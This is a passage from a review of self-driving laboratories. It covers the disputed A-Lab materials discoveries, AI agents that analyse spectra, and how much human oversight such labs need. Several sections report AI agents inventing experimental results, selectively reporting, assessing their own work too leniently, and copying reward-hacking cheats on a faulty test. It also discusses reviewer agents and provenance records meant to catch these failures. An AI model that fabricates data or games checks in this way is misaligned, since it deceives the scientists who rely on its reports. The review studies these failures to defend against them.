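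2. Ordered and disordered versions of a compound are different materials, because disorder can change magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.
3. If order is the only difference between a predicted material and a known one, the claim of novelty needs evidence of order.
4. A good fit to the predicted structure is not enough. It must be better than the fit to known compounds that the same ingredients could form.
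5. None of the A-Lab's products met this standard, so the laboratory had not discovered any new materials.

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as full successes, though these are not the same 36 as in the later correction. The other seven contained less than 50% of the target. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products classed as full successes.

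| Problem | Number of the 36 affected |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The finding that two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds comes from the 24 cases in the third row. The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others.

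Magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, is the clearest case. The predicted ordered version should have a diffraction peak near 21.1°, but the sample had none. The unit cell's edge length also pointed to a solid solution, measuring 4.203 ångströms, compared with 4.214 for magnesium oxide and 4.172 for nickel oxide. If edge length varies linearly with composition, 74% of the sample's metal atoms were magnesium, close to the 75% in the recipe. The robots had therefore mixed the powders in the right proportions, but they had made a member of the well-studied series of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide solid solutions instead of the predicted ordered version.

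For other targets, the data could not show whether the product was ordered or disordered. Five were lead antimony oxides, each with another metal such as tin or iron, and the disordered versions of all five had been in the literature since the 1980s. The predicted diffraction pattern of the ordered tin compound is almost identical to that of the disordered one. For another target, a magnesium vanadium copper oxide, the peak that would have shown order was at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

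Some samples may not have contained the target in any form. The original fit to the pattern of a supposed barium zirconium tin oxide left several obvious peaks unexplained. The critics' fit, which used two known compounds and two leftover ingredients, accounted for all the obvious peaks.

Leeman and colleagues did not have the original data files, so they reconstructed the patterns from published charts and did not present their fits as definitive. They also did not argue that the ordered materials were impossible to make. Their analysis is strong evidence against the claim of discovery, but weaker evidence of what each powder contained.

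### The reply

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 to an early version of the criticism. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted more data and agreed that a person could do a better refinement. He wrote that the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", not to match the best human analysis.

The formal reply came with the correction and has three parts. First, a disordered version of a target counts as a success if it keeps the target's crystal structure and overall composition. Second, "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Third, the team had refined all the patterns again by hand. For the 36 remaining successes, Szymanski and colleagues report that they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed this new analysis.

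The first part is a reasonable definition for a test of synthesis, and the methods section of the 2023 paper already allowed disordered versions. The second part is harder to reconcile with the original text. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that 52 of the 58 targets had "no previous synthesis reports, to the best of our knowledge", a claim about the scientific literature. The corrected paper says instead that many targets had earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions.

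The critics therefore won the argument about novelty. The A-Lab team has better support for a narrower claim, that its robots and recipes often produced a powder containing the intended elements in the intended framework, sometimes with prominent by-products. The two sides still disagree about how many targets were made. Leeman and colleagues accepted only three, all of them already reported, and found the X-ray data fully convincing for only one, CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose yield ARROWS3 had raised to 75%.

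### An assumption shared by prediction and check

An independent check does not rest on the data, model or assumption that produced the claim. The A-Lab's X-ray scans were new data, but the assumption that atoms are ordered affected several stages of the process:

- The Materials Project contained no disordered crystals. A known disordered compound therefore had no entry there, and its ordered counterpart could appear as "theoretical" and pass for new.
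- The stability calculation also used the ordered version.
- The analysis software simulated the target's diffraction pattern from the same ordered structure.

The X-ray check could detect a failed reaction, because unreacted powders have very different patterns, but it could not reliably detect disordered atoms if the ordered and disordered versions of the material had nearly the same pattern. For example, if the disordered version is twice as likely as the ordered one before the scan, and each would give a good fit 95% of the time, the disordered version is still twice as likely after a good fit. With the same starting odds, finding a peak that appears in 95% of ordered samples and 5% of disordered ones would make the ordered version 9.5 times as likely as the disordered one.

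The check sometimes revealed disorder. When an automatic fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, people tried fitting a disordered version of the target and counted a good fit as a success. But the novelty search had covered the ordered version, so it didn't establish whether the disordered one was new. The team should have repeated the search after changing the identification.

The experiments were better at exposing errors in the calculated energies. Every attempt to make one lanthanum manganese oxide, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced a simpler compound, LaMnO₃, instead. The calculations had rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists make it routinely. The team traced the failure to a probable error in the calculation.

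Checking for order requires a test that would give different results for the ordered and disordered versions, such as a scan that includes the peak that distinguishes them, or neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues also recommend measuring the elements present, although this gives only an average if the powder is a mixture.

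*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to 34 predicted compounds, mostly alloys or similar metallic compounds. The University of Florida team melted the ingredients in an electric arc and fitted both ordered and disordered models to the X-ray patterns. A prediction counted as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 passed. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and many of the rest separated into several phases.

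That 9% success rate does not estimate the A-Lab's true rate, because the chemistry and synthesis method were different. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from one well-understood chemical family, formed with the right order. The new study is more useful as a test of the screening. The team learned only from a later, more thorough literature search that three of its products were already known. One of them, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was already in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical", the same label the A-Lab used to choose its targets.

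A simple filter might have avoided many of the disordered products. The team used a model that estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It gave the three successes probabilities of 18–20%, and nine of the ten disordered products more than 50%. Several targets with low probabilities still failed in other ways.

### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, is a harder test of this explanation because its developers knew about the problem. Their process already tried to match ordered predictions with known disordered structures, according to the review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026). In January 2025, the developers presented TaCr₂O₆ as a new material that MatterGen had predicted and people had then made. They reported that the sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium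 sharing the same positions in a ratio of one to two.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample belonged to a known family. In 1971, chemists reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and in 1972 they published its structure. The oxide's unit cell differs from that of the supposedly new material by 0.03% in one direction and 0.6% in another. The atoms appear to be arranged differently only because one structure is rotated by 90° relative to the other. The known compound was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty.

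Juelsholt also refitted the published X-ray data. The original fit had set the atoms' vibrations to zero, which is physically impossible. Vibrations weaken some peaks, so leaving them out can distort the estimated composition.

| | Original fit | Juelsholt's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Tantalum share of the metal atoms in the main phase | 33% | 43% |
| Chromium oxide impurity, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Mismatch with the data (χ², lower is better) | 3.6 | 1.5 |

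The two fits imply similar ratios of chromium to tantalum atoms for the whole powder, about 2.1 in the original and 1.8 in Juelsholt's. An elemental analysis of the whole powder would therefore do little to decide between them. Measuring the composition of individual grains would help more. Juelsholt had to guess a correction for the instrument and acknowledges that the new composition could also be wrong.

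The shared assumption of order explains why the model proposed an ordered crystal, but not the later error. The developers recognised that their sample was disordered, then erred in comparing it with known materials. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported the exact one-to-two composition, and that chemists disagree about whether a new composition in a known series is a new material. An unusually useful property could justify calling it one, but the sample was less resistant to compression than the 1971 compound, at 169 gigapascals against 181.

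The only other known compounds Juelsholt found among MatterGen's published predictions were some iron-based oxides that the model's developers had already flagged as probably disordered. The case therefore does not show that MatterGen mostly reproduces known materials.

### Language models that read spectra

The A-Lab used specialised analysis programs. In newer systems, a general language model supervises the analysis or does it directly. Wakabayashi and Ogawa tested the first approach at the Japanese company NTT in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026). Their agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and analysed stored light-transmission spectra from 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor.

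A fixed script calculated each film's Urbach energy, which measures how gradually light absorption fades just below the energy at which the material starts to absorb strongly. A lower value usually means a cleaner crystal. The script searched for a straight section in a plot of the logarithm of absorption against photon energy, then calculated the Urbach energy from its slope. It rejected any section whose R², a measure of straightness, was below 0.995.

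The script returned a value for 183 spectra, and the agent accepted every value. For the other 20, the agent had at most three attempts, in which it could shift the section slightly or lower the R² threshold to no less than 0.989, but could not change the data or the formula. It recovered values for 16 spectra and reported no value for the other 4. One of those four had no clear absorption edge, so any straight section would have been arbitrary.

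These limits make the repairs easy to review, but 13 of the 16 depended on a lower threshold. One repaired film had an Urbach energy of 1,573 meV, while the next highest was 585 meV. The higher value came from only nine data points, and the agent noted that wider sections were curved. An optimiser given the value without the note would treat the film's growth conditions as exceptionally bad.

The agent's main check was to move the section slightly and see whether the answer changed. This can expose an unstable fit, but it is not an independent check because it uses the same spectrum and formula. Wakabayashi and Ogawa point out that their test does not establish whether the agent can recognise a calculation that finishes normally but gives a physically wrong value. That was the main problem at the A-Lab. The agent accepted all 183 values, which could mean that they were all sound or that it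 missed some bad ones. Measuring crystal quality separately on a sample of the films would help to tell which.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which a language model, Claude Opus 5, did the whole analysis of one routine sample. It received a contract laboratory's raw files and short plain-language instructions. One file came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows the surroundings of a molecule's hydrogen atoms, and the other from a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer.

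Claude finished the NMR analysis in 23 minutes and the other analysis in 19. A chemist typically needs 30 to 60 minutes for such a sample. Claude's hydrogen counts were within 0.08 of the laboratory's for each peak, and it calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

Claude also flagged four broad NMR peaks as probably coming from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this, so Anthropic gave Claude the data file. Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Its corrected conclusion matched the laboratory operator's.

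The checks in the two studies varied in how independent they were.

| Check | What it shares with the original analysis | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wakabayashi and Ogawa: nearby sections of the plot | The spectrum and the formula | An unstable fit |
| Anthropic: the instrument's recorded totals for 2,664 scans | The data file | A mistake in decoding the file |
| Anthropic: the laboratory's own results | The raw data | A mistake in Claude's processing |
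| Anthropic: the heavy-water run | The compound and the type of instrument | A wrong assignment of certain hydrogens |

Only the heavy-water run added new physical evidence about the molecule. The close agreement between the two purity figures shows that Claude processed the file correctly. But both figures measure each component's share of the ultraviolet absorption, so both would be wrong if an impurity absorbed little ultraviolet light. Anthropic was also testing its own model, and it used a single sample.

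The test did not involve identifying an unexpected product. The mass spectrometer gave a molecular mass of 504 to the nearest whole unit. Many molecules share that mass, including isomers, which contain the same atoms connected differently. In a closed loop, a reaction might produce an isomer of the intended compound with a similar purity reading. The agent would then have to compare the NMR spectrum with those expected for both molecules.

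## Whether an agent's report matches the experiment

In Anthropic's heavy-water test, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared when only two had. The run had taken place, but Claude had misread the data. A reader could not have told from that sentence alone whether the agent had misread the data or never opened the file.

A report is faithful if a reader can trace every result in it to a run that took place. The false 100% yield in the dye campaign came from a real absorbance reading of 1.00, so a report of that reading would be faithful even though the agent interpreted it wrongly. The A-Lab's disputed identifications also rested on real scans. Further experiments can correct misreadings, but they are less useful for catching invented results. If an agent invents a yield of 62% and a later run happens to give 62%, the first report is still unfaithful.

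### Estimates, omissions and explanations

Suppose the surrogate model predicts a 58% yield for run 22 of the yield campaign, and the run fails. If the agent enters 58% among the measured yields, it reports a measurement that was never made, although the same number would be fine in a column headed "predicted". Because the entry matches the surrogate's prediction, the prediction stays at 58% but its uncertainty shrinks, as if the robot had measured that yield. The optimiser then has less reason to try those conditions again.

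Leaving out runs is harder to classify, because every remaining number can be genuine. If the true yield is 62% and single results have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest of five repeats will average about 65.5%. An agent that reports only the highest adds about 3.5 points on average without inventing any data. The report is unfaithful if it presents that number as an average or as the only run. If it calls the number the best single result, it is faithful but incomplete, because the reader also needs the other four. Excluding a run because the pump drew air is reasonable if the report gives the reason.

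An agent may also explain a choice after seeing the result. For example, it might try 80 °C because the optimiser suggested it, get a good yield, and then write that it had expected the catalyst to break down at higher temperatures. A chemist can trace the yield to the experimental record, but can trace the expectation only if the agent noted it before the run. Without such a note, the explanation may still be right, but the chemist should treat it as a new hypothesis and test it with new data.

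A report can also pair a real result with the wrong run's conditions, such as run 13's yield of 62% with the conditions of run 14. A program that only searched the logs for "62%" would find it and pass the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) deals with such misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents.

### Invented results in Google's study

The Google team behind the furnace experiments also measured how often its agents' papers contained invented results. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* describes a double-blind study in which 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of papers that agents had produced from start to finish. TechFeed puts the number of papers at 150, or three reviews each, and gives these rates:

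| | Co-Scientist with reliability modules | Co-Scientist without them | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely invented data | 0% | – | 44% |
| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | – | 60% |

The team tried two remedies. One changed the reward, the score that the system tries to raise, to penalise fabrication and plagiarism. The other compared the numbers in each draft with the logs of the code that had run, and removed claims that did not match.

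According to *AgentRxiv* (2025), some papers by an earlier system, Agent Laboratory, contained results that did not match its experiments, and its reward function probably favoured papers that reported higher scores. An agent rewarded this way can gain as much by changing the score it reports as by improving its method. However, when Agent Laboratory's code kept crashing and it ran out of attempts, it generally reported that it had not tested the method properly.

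If Google divided the 150 papers evenly, 4% would be 2 papers out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 13%. The drop from 46% is still far too large to be due to chance. These figures do not separate the effects of the two remedies, so one of them may have caused most of the drop.

According to TechFeed, lead author Samuel Schmidgall described methods sections that still did not match the code, as well as selective reporting. Comparing a paper's numbers with the logs cannot detect selective reporting, because the reported numbers match the logs even when other results are left out.

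All these rates come from computational work, where the experiment is a program that logs its result. They do not apply to the furnace experiments, which people led. A laboratory could compare an agent's numbers with instrument files in the same way, but the comparison would not catch false readings from a faulty instrument.

A stricter test in October 2026, also of computational work, gave much worse results. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers in fields that included computational chemistry and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that never happened or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

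That 84% is not comparable with Google's 4%. In *Beyond fabrication*, a paper passed only if it met every counted criterion, including a match between the described method and the code, so a single discrepancy could fail it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports wide differences between agents: GPT-6 Astra passed 11 times out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol six times and Claude Opus 5.5 four times, while the other six agents never passed.

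### A higher score without better answers

Google's paper also contains a case where a genuine score rose much more than quality did. Co-Scientist, working without people after the initial set-up, designed Agent_H, a program that answers medical questions by producing and refining many candidate answers. Agent_H beat six leading models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

Three physicians compared Agent_H's answers with those of an ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which was which. TechFeed reports that Agent_H had a statistically significant advantage in only one of nine categories, a lower risk of harmful answers. An automatic grader's scores correlated poorly with the physicians' judgements. The paper's abstract mentions Agent_H's benchmark lead and the reduced risk of harm but leaves out the other eight categories.

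The benchmark scores were real, so a report of them is faithful, and tracing them to their source would not have revealed the problem. Revealing it took a second measure, the physicians' judgement, as it had in the dye campaign. Unlike the dye's yield, quality did not fall, and it may have improved by a small amount that three physicians could easily miss.

### Whether a second agent is an adequate check

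A laboratory could have another agent review each report before a person reads it. This costs little, and a reviewer with the raw files can redo every calculation. But agents are often poor judges of research, especially their own. According to EconoTimes, human or automated reviewers in *Into the Unknown* found 58 of 64 self-assessments too lenient. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, cite a similar result from chemistry, where the developers of ChemCrow found that GPT-4, now an old model, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated itself.

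A separate reviewer can also miss obvious signs. One task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gave agents a manuscript with invented data in which every result ended in the same digit. If final digits are random, 20 genuine readings would all end in the same digit about once in 10^19 tries. Only one combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, caught this. The same model missed it in Hermes Agent, so choosing a capable model is not enough.

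One weakness of the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* was that its judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the model with the best pass rate. GPT-6 Astra may have written the most honest papers, but a judge may also miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. It assessed each paper four times, which reduces random errors but doesn't help with mistakes it consistently misses. A more independent reviewer would come from another developer and work from the raw files before seeing the first agent's conclusions.

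Bad practice may spread even if a reviewer catches nearly all of it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

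Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass the faulty test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there cheated too.

These were not laboratory tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. For the result to carry over to a closed experimental loop, four things would have to be true:

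- Agents can see one another's earlier work, as they can when they share a campaign's results.
- Honest work fails a check. For example, someone might mix the known-answer solution at the wrong strength, so that a well-calibrated chromatograph fails every time.
- An agent can pass the check without fixing the problem, perhaps by editing the calibration until the solution gives the expected reading.
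- The agents run on a model that copies cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The first two conditions could easily arise in a laboratory. The third depends on permissions, and the specification for the yield campaign rules it out by barring the agent from changing the calibration or the analysis code. The fourth varies so much between models that a laboratory would have to test the model it uses.

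Vaid's other experiments suggest some precautions. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each campaign with a new agent might therefore remove most of the carry-over. A laboratory could also hide rejected work from its agents while keeping it for people to inspect, although Vaid leaves the effect of removing rejected work to future research.

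### Tracing one yield back to its source

A 2026 exchange in the journal *Chem* concerned trust in experimental agents and "fragile eloquence". The phrase could describe a fluent report containing a number that proves unsupported when a reader traces it to its source. A provenance record lets the reader trace the number without relying on the agent's prose.

Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes an invented reference, a score that does not reappear when the code runs again, and a misdescribed method as breaks in a chain of evidence. The framework builds the chain as the work proceeds, whereas earlier agents wrote a paper first and then tried to link its claims to evidence. For run 13 of the yield campaign, the chain might look like this:

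| Link | Stored entry |
|---|---|
| Reported result | 62% yield at 80 °C with 2% catalyst for 30 minutes |
| Calculation | Product peak 620, internal standard peak 1,000; 0.62 millimoles of P out of a possible 1.00 |
| Processing settings | Product peak measured from 6.1 to 6.4 minutes; calibration file from day 2 |
| Raw file | The complete chromatogram, with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file |
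| Injection | Number 15, from well B1, started at 14:20 |
| Well | B1, filled from vial 13 at 13:50, with the plate's barcode |
| Vial | Weights of everything added, and the heating block's temperature log |

A chemist who applies the stored settings to the raw file should get 62% again. If the agent had instead reported 68%, the settings might show that it had measured the peak from 6.1 to 6.6 minutes, which included a neighbouring impurity with an area of 60 and raised the total from 620 to 680. The chemist could then trace the 68% to a real run and see which choice added the 6 points. With only the final number, the chemist could not tell whether the agent had used a bad setting or invented the result.

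The chain proves the run happened only if the agent cannot write the evidence itself. An agent that can create raw files could invent a chromatogram to match the yield it reports, and the fingerprint would still match. The instrument's own software should therefore save the file and its fingerprint somewhere the agent can read but not change. King observes that nature, unlike a human opponent, does not try to deceive the scientist, but this applies to the experiment and not to the agent's report, which needs a separate check.

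A complete chain also does not prove that the interpretation is right. If another compound leaves the chromatograph at 6.2 minutes, the product peak includes it, but every link in the table stays the same. With the record, a chemist could look for the mistake by reanalyzing the raw file, or by using the vial number to find the sample and test it by another method.

Published systems often lack the records needed to check an agent's report against the experiment. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, mostly for computational research, and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. They note that the early robot scientists stored their hypotheses and the origins of their results in machine-readable form, so an outsider could audit each claim.

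To find runs that the agent left out of its report, the chemist has to start from the instrument's list of injections and check each one against the report. Tracing reported results back to the instrument cannot reveal these runs. The yield campaign's 48 planned vials and five known-answer solutions make 53 injections if the instrument measures each once, and two permitted retries would bring the total to 55. If the list shows 57, at least two injections need an explanation, even if every number in the agent's report is genuine.

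## How much human oversight the loops need

Every human check takes time, including a chemist's comparison of an instrument's injection list with an agent's report. Laboratories can have a person approve every cycle before it runs (per-round approval), or have a person set the campaign limits and call them only when something falls outside those limits (exception-only oversight). Many campaigns fall between the two, partly because oversight consists of several jobs.

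### Five separate jobs

1. Setting goals means choosing the objective, the metric and the limits.
2. Approving actions means deciding whether a proposed experiment may run.
3. Handling faults means dealing with jams, spills and failed samples.
4. Verifying results means deciding whether a claim is true.
5. Stopping the run means ending a campaign that is finished, pointless or dangerous.

A laboratory can automate some of these jobs and leave the rest to people, as two familiar examples show.

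| Job | A-Lab in Berkeley | Toronto oxidant screen |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People decide what to look for | A researcher stated the needs, and the agent drafted the limits |
| Approving actions | Software chooses each recipe | The researcher approved the campaign once, and software checked each request |
| Handling faults | The robots halt and a student gets an alert | The agent flagged failed wells, and the researcher asked for two more attempts |
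| Verifying results | Software in 2023, then people for the 2026 correction | Three chemists, and a comparison with a known sample of the dye |
| Stopping the run | Software stops work on a target that makes up over half the product | An injection limit, plus stop controls that nobody used |

Liu and colleagues in Toronto had three organic chemists independently review the agent's identification of the dye. The team also made the dye by a published method and confirmed that it behaved the same way in the instrument. The agent needed no approval for individual measurements, but people checked its main chemical conclusion more thoroughly than they had checked most of the A-Lab's claims in 2023.

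### Scales of autonomy

Most published scales give a laboratory a single level, much as engineers do for self-driving cars. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, list five levels: assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. They put the A-Lab at the fourth. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at the fifth and describes its loop as "entirely independent of human supervision".

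The two papers' ratings cannot both be right for the A-Lab as a whole, but each fits part of it. The lab's software could choose its next recipe without help, which supports the higher rating. But the lab still relied on people to handle faults, and a student had to wake up when a rack jammed. Its identifications also needed a great deal of human work later.

The right level of oversight also depends on the equipment. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* recommends against full autonomy at national facilities that many research groups share, because failures there are expensive and each group brings a different experiment. An agent that is good enough for a chemist's own plate reader may therefore be too risky for a shared X-ray source.

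*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) adds "dark" laboratories, which keep running through faults, to robotic and self-driving ones, and places all three on a spectrum. But handling faults and choosing experiments are separate abilities. A screening robot, for example, can recover from jams all weekend without choosing any experiments. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying failure recovery and human involvement separately.

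A laboratory's level of autonomy can also change. *Safe-SDL* proposes that a system gain autonomy by demonstrating competence, not by running for a set time. After a safety incident, it would drop back automatically and advance again only after people had found the cause and verified the fix. If each of the five jobs had its own level, the drop could apply to fewer of them. For example, if monitoring missed a leak, people could take over fault handling while the optimiser continued to choose experiments. They would need to know the cause first, so it makes sense to pause everything until they do.

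### Who wants people to do what

Much of the disagreement about autonomy arises because people are talking about different jobs. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, stresses what machines can take over, and asks, "Can you build an AI that acts like a scientist?" Sisson describes the people there as "architects of the process", who improve the machines and set the direction of research. This view leaves routine experiments to the laboratory but does not rule out human verification. Chemistry World quotes a co-author of the A-Lab paper as saying, "A human in the loop is still required."

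Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Varinia Bernales, who led the Toronto study, focus mainly on when an agent should need approval. They want a researcher to define where the agent may act and software to enforce those limits, so that the agent can work within them without asking each time.

Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton were among the chemists who challenged the A-Lab's discoveries. They objected to how the discoveries were verified, and in practice their standard requires an expert to examine every claim of a new material. The same standard applies to materials made by hand, and a laboratory could meet it while letting software choose all the recipes.

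Christoph Scheurer and Karsten Reuter want people to keep control of the goals. According to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (January 2025), they argue that AI can find the best experiments within a given framework but cannot yet question the framework or redefine the scientific question. Agents have since become more flexible. Óptima, for example, detected that its own program was treating failed measurements as bad results, but people still chose the question it worked on.

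Shi Xuan Leong and colleagues discuss oversight in terms of safety in *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024). They compare self-driving laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and warn of accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. Aspuru-Guzik and Bernales are co-authors, so they support both bounded agents and stronger safeguards.

### The argument for exception-only oversight

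The case for calling people only when needed rests on three premises:

1. An agent's routine choices within approved limits are reliable enough.
2. The system detects whatever falls outside the limits.
3. Errors that escape detection are cheap or reversible.

If all three are true, people need only set the limits and respond when called. Liu and colleagues come close to this view when they describe moving human effort from routine cycles to exceptional decisions, but they do not claim to have established every premise.

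The Toronto campaign gives some support to the first premise, about routine choices. The agent submitted 13 wells during its longest stretch without a message from the researcher, but this is a small sample. Even if one in five submissions needed a person, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 13 did.

People also make poor choices, so the optimiser's choices should be compared with a chemist's. *Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes a 2021 contest between 50 expert chemists and 50 runs of an optimiser. The chemists did better in the first round, but the optimiser overtook their average within three simulated workdays. Requiring a chemist to approve each of its later choices could easily have made the search worse.

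A more serious problem is that a search can fail even when every choice in it is acceptable. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne. The goal was to find the best way to coat a surface with a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons, from 4,320 combinations of coating speed, temperature, concentration and groove width. After 21 initial experiments, a Bayesian optimiser improved the films for 12 trials and then stalled.

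A program the researchers call an AI advisor detected the decline. It compared several prediction models, recommended a different one, and showed which settings mattered most. The researchers changed the model and narrowed the ranges. About 20 trials later, Polybot had made a film that scored about 30% higher than the best one made using the old model.

None of the disappointing films had broken a limit, so an agent that reported only violations would not have called anyone. Treating lack of progress as an exception too would fix this. In the yield campaign, the stopping rule already ends the search after two batches with little improvement. At that point, the agent could instead call the chemist, who might widen the temperature range or end the search.

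The second premise, about detection, is easiest to defend for requests. Software can compare every proposed temperature with an approved range, and the Toronto checks refused 12 requests for clear reasons. The premise is much weaker for physical events and interpretations, because a silent fault stays within every monitored limit. The oxygen that leaked into Google's furnace and the disordered crystals at the A-Lab did not violate any rule that the software was checking.

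The agent's call for human help can also fail, and the Toronto team has not yet tested one. A laboratory that relies on these calls should test them with planted faults before it leaves an agent alone overnight.

Most single mistakes in a small-scale campaign do little harm. A failed vial wastes some reagent and perhaps an hour, and the robot can make another. But a false result that misdirects the search can waste a whole campaign, and some errors do permanent damage, such as starting a fire or destroying an irreplaceable sample.

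Errors are also harder to correct after publication. The A-Lab's claim of 41 new compounds went uncorrected for 26 months. A month after the correction, in February 2026, Brown and colleagues published a review that still gave the original figure, presumably because they had written it earlier. A chemist could have re-examined the 41 X-ray patterns in a few days before publication, but nobody can find and correct every paper that repeated the number.

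*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper, points out that scientists can question and sanction a human contributor but not an agent. If an unsupervised agent reports a false discovery, a person is still responsible for it but may know little about how the agent reached it.

The third premise is therefore reasonable when a mistake would only waste a vial, but not when it could cause a dangerous reaction or lead to a false published discovery. A laboratory could use exception-only oversight for the ordinary runs of a campaign and still require a person to approve new hazards and verify results before publication.

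### Whether the person who answers can help

The argument also holds only if the person who receives a call can fix the problem. Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested this with six volunteers who operated a robot arm remotely and had little experience of remote control. The volunteers saw the laboratory through a camera on the robot's wrist and steered with a 3D mouse. They had to finish an interrupted vial transfer, replace a missing vial holder, or pick up a fallen vial.

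In the interrupted transfer, operators succeeded in 10 of 14 trials (71%) when one central knob controlled every movement, and in 12 of 14 (86%) when separate keys controlled some of the rotations, a difference of only two trials. Failures included collisions and excessive force, which could ruin a paused experiment.

In a second study, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers, and they improved with practice. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, but all eight succeeded on the sixth. Someone who gets an alert twice a year may never get enough practice to do better than a beginner.

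*Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) explains that automation leaves operators with rare and difficult failures while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Regular drills would help. So would letting people run an occasional campaign by hand, though this loses some of the time that automation saves.

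### People, machines and teams

The classic comparison of people, machines and teams of both predates language-model agents. *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019) studied how a very large molybdenum and cerium cluster crystallises. People alone made predictions with 66.3% accuracy, an algorithm alone with 71.8%, and teams with 75.6%. Teams beat the algorithm by 3.8 points, and the uncertainty on the team score was 1.8 points.

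The result may depend on who is on the team. In the same group's earlier study, *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates*, the two human experimenters used noticeably different strategies, which the researchers attributed partly to personal and chemical biases.

Newer studies also suggest that people can help by redirecting a search. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Cornell University that heats thin oxide films with a laser and identifies the resulting crystals by X-ray diffraction. Software cycles through a list of crystals and looks for the best conditions for making each one. A scientist can remove a crystal from the list when its best conditions are already clear or it looks impossible to make, so the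 remaining experiments go to more useful targets.

Chang and colleagues report that human input made the search significantly more efficient in simulations based on real data. Simulations can show how much a well-chosen target helps, but not how often a scientist under time pressure would choose one.

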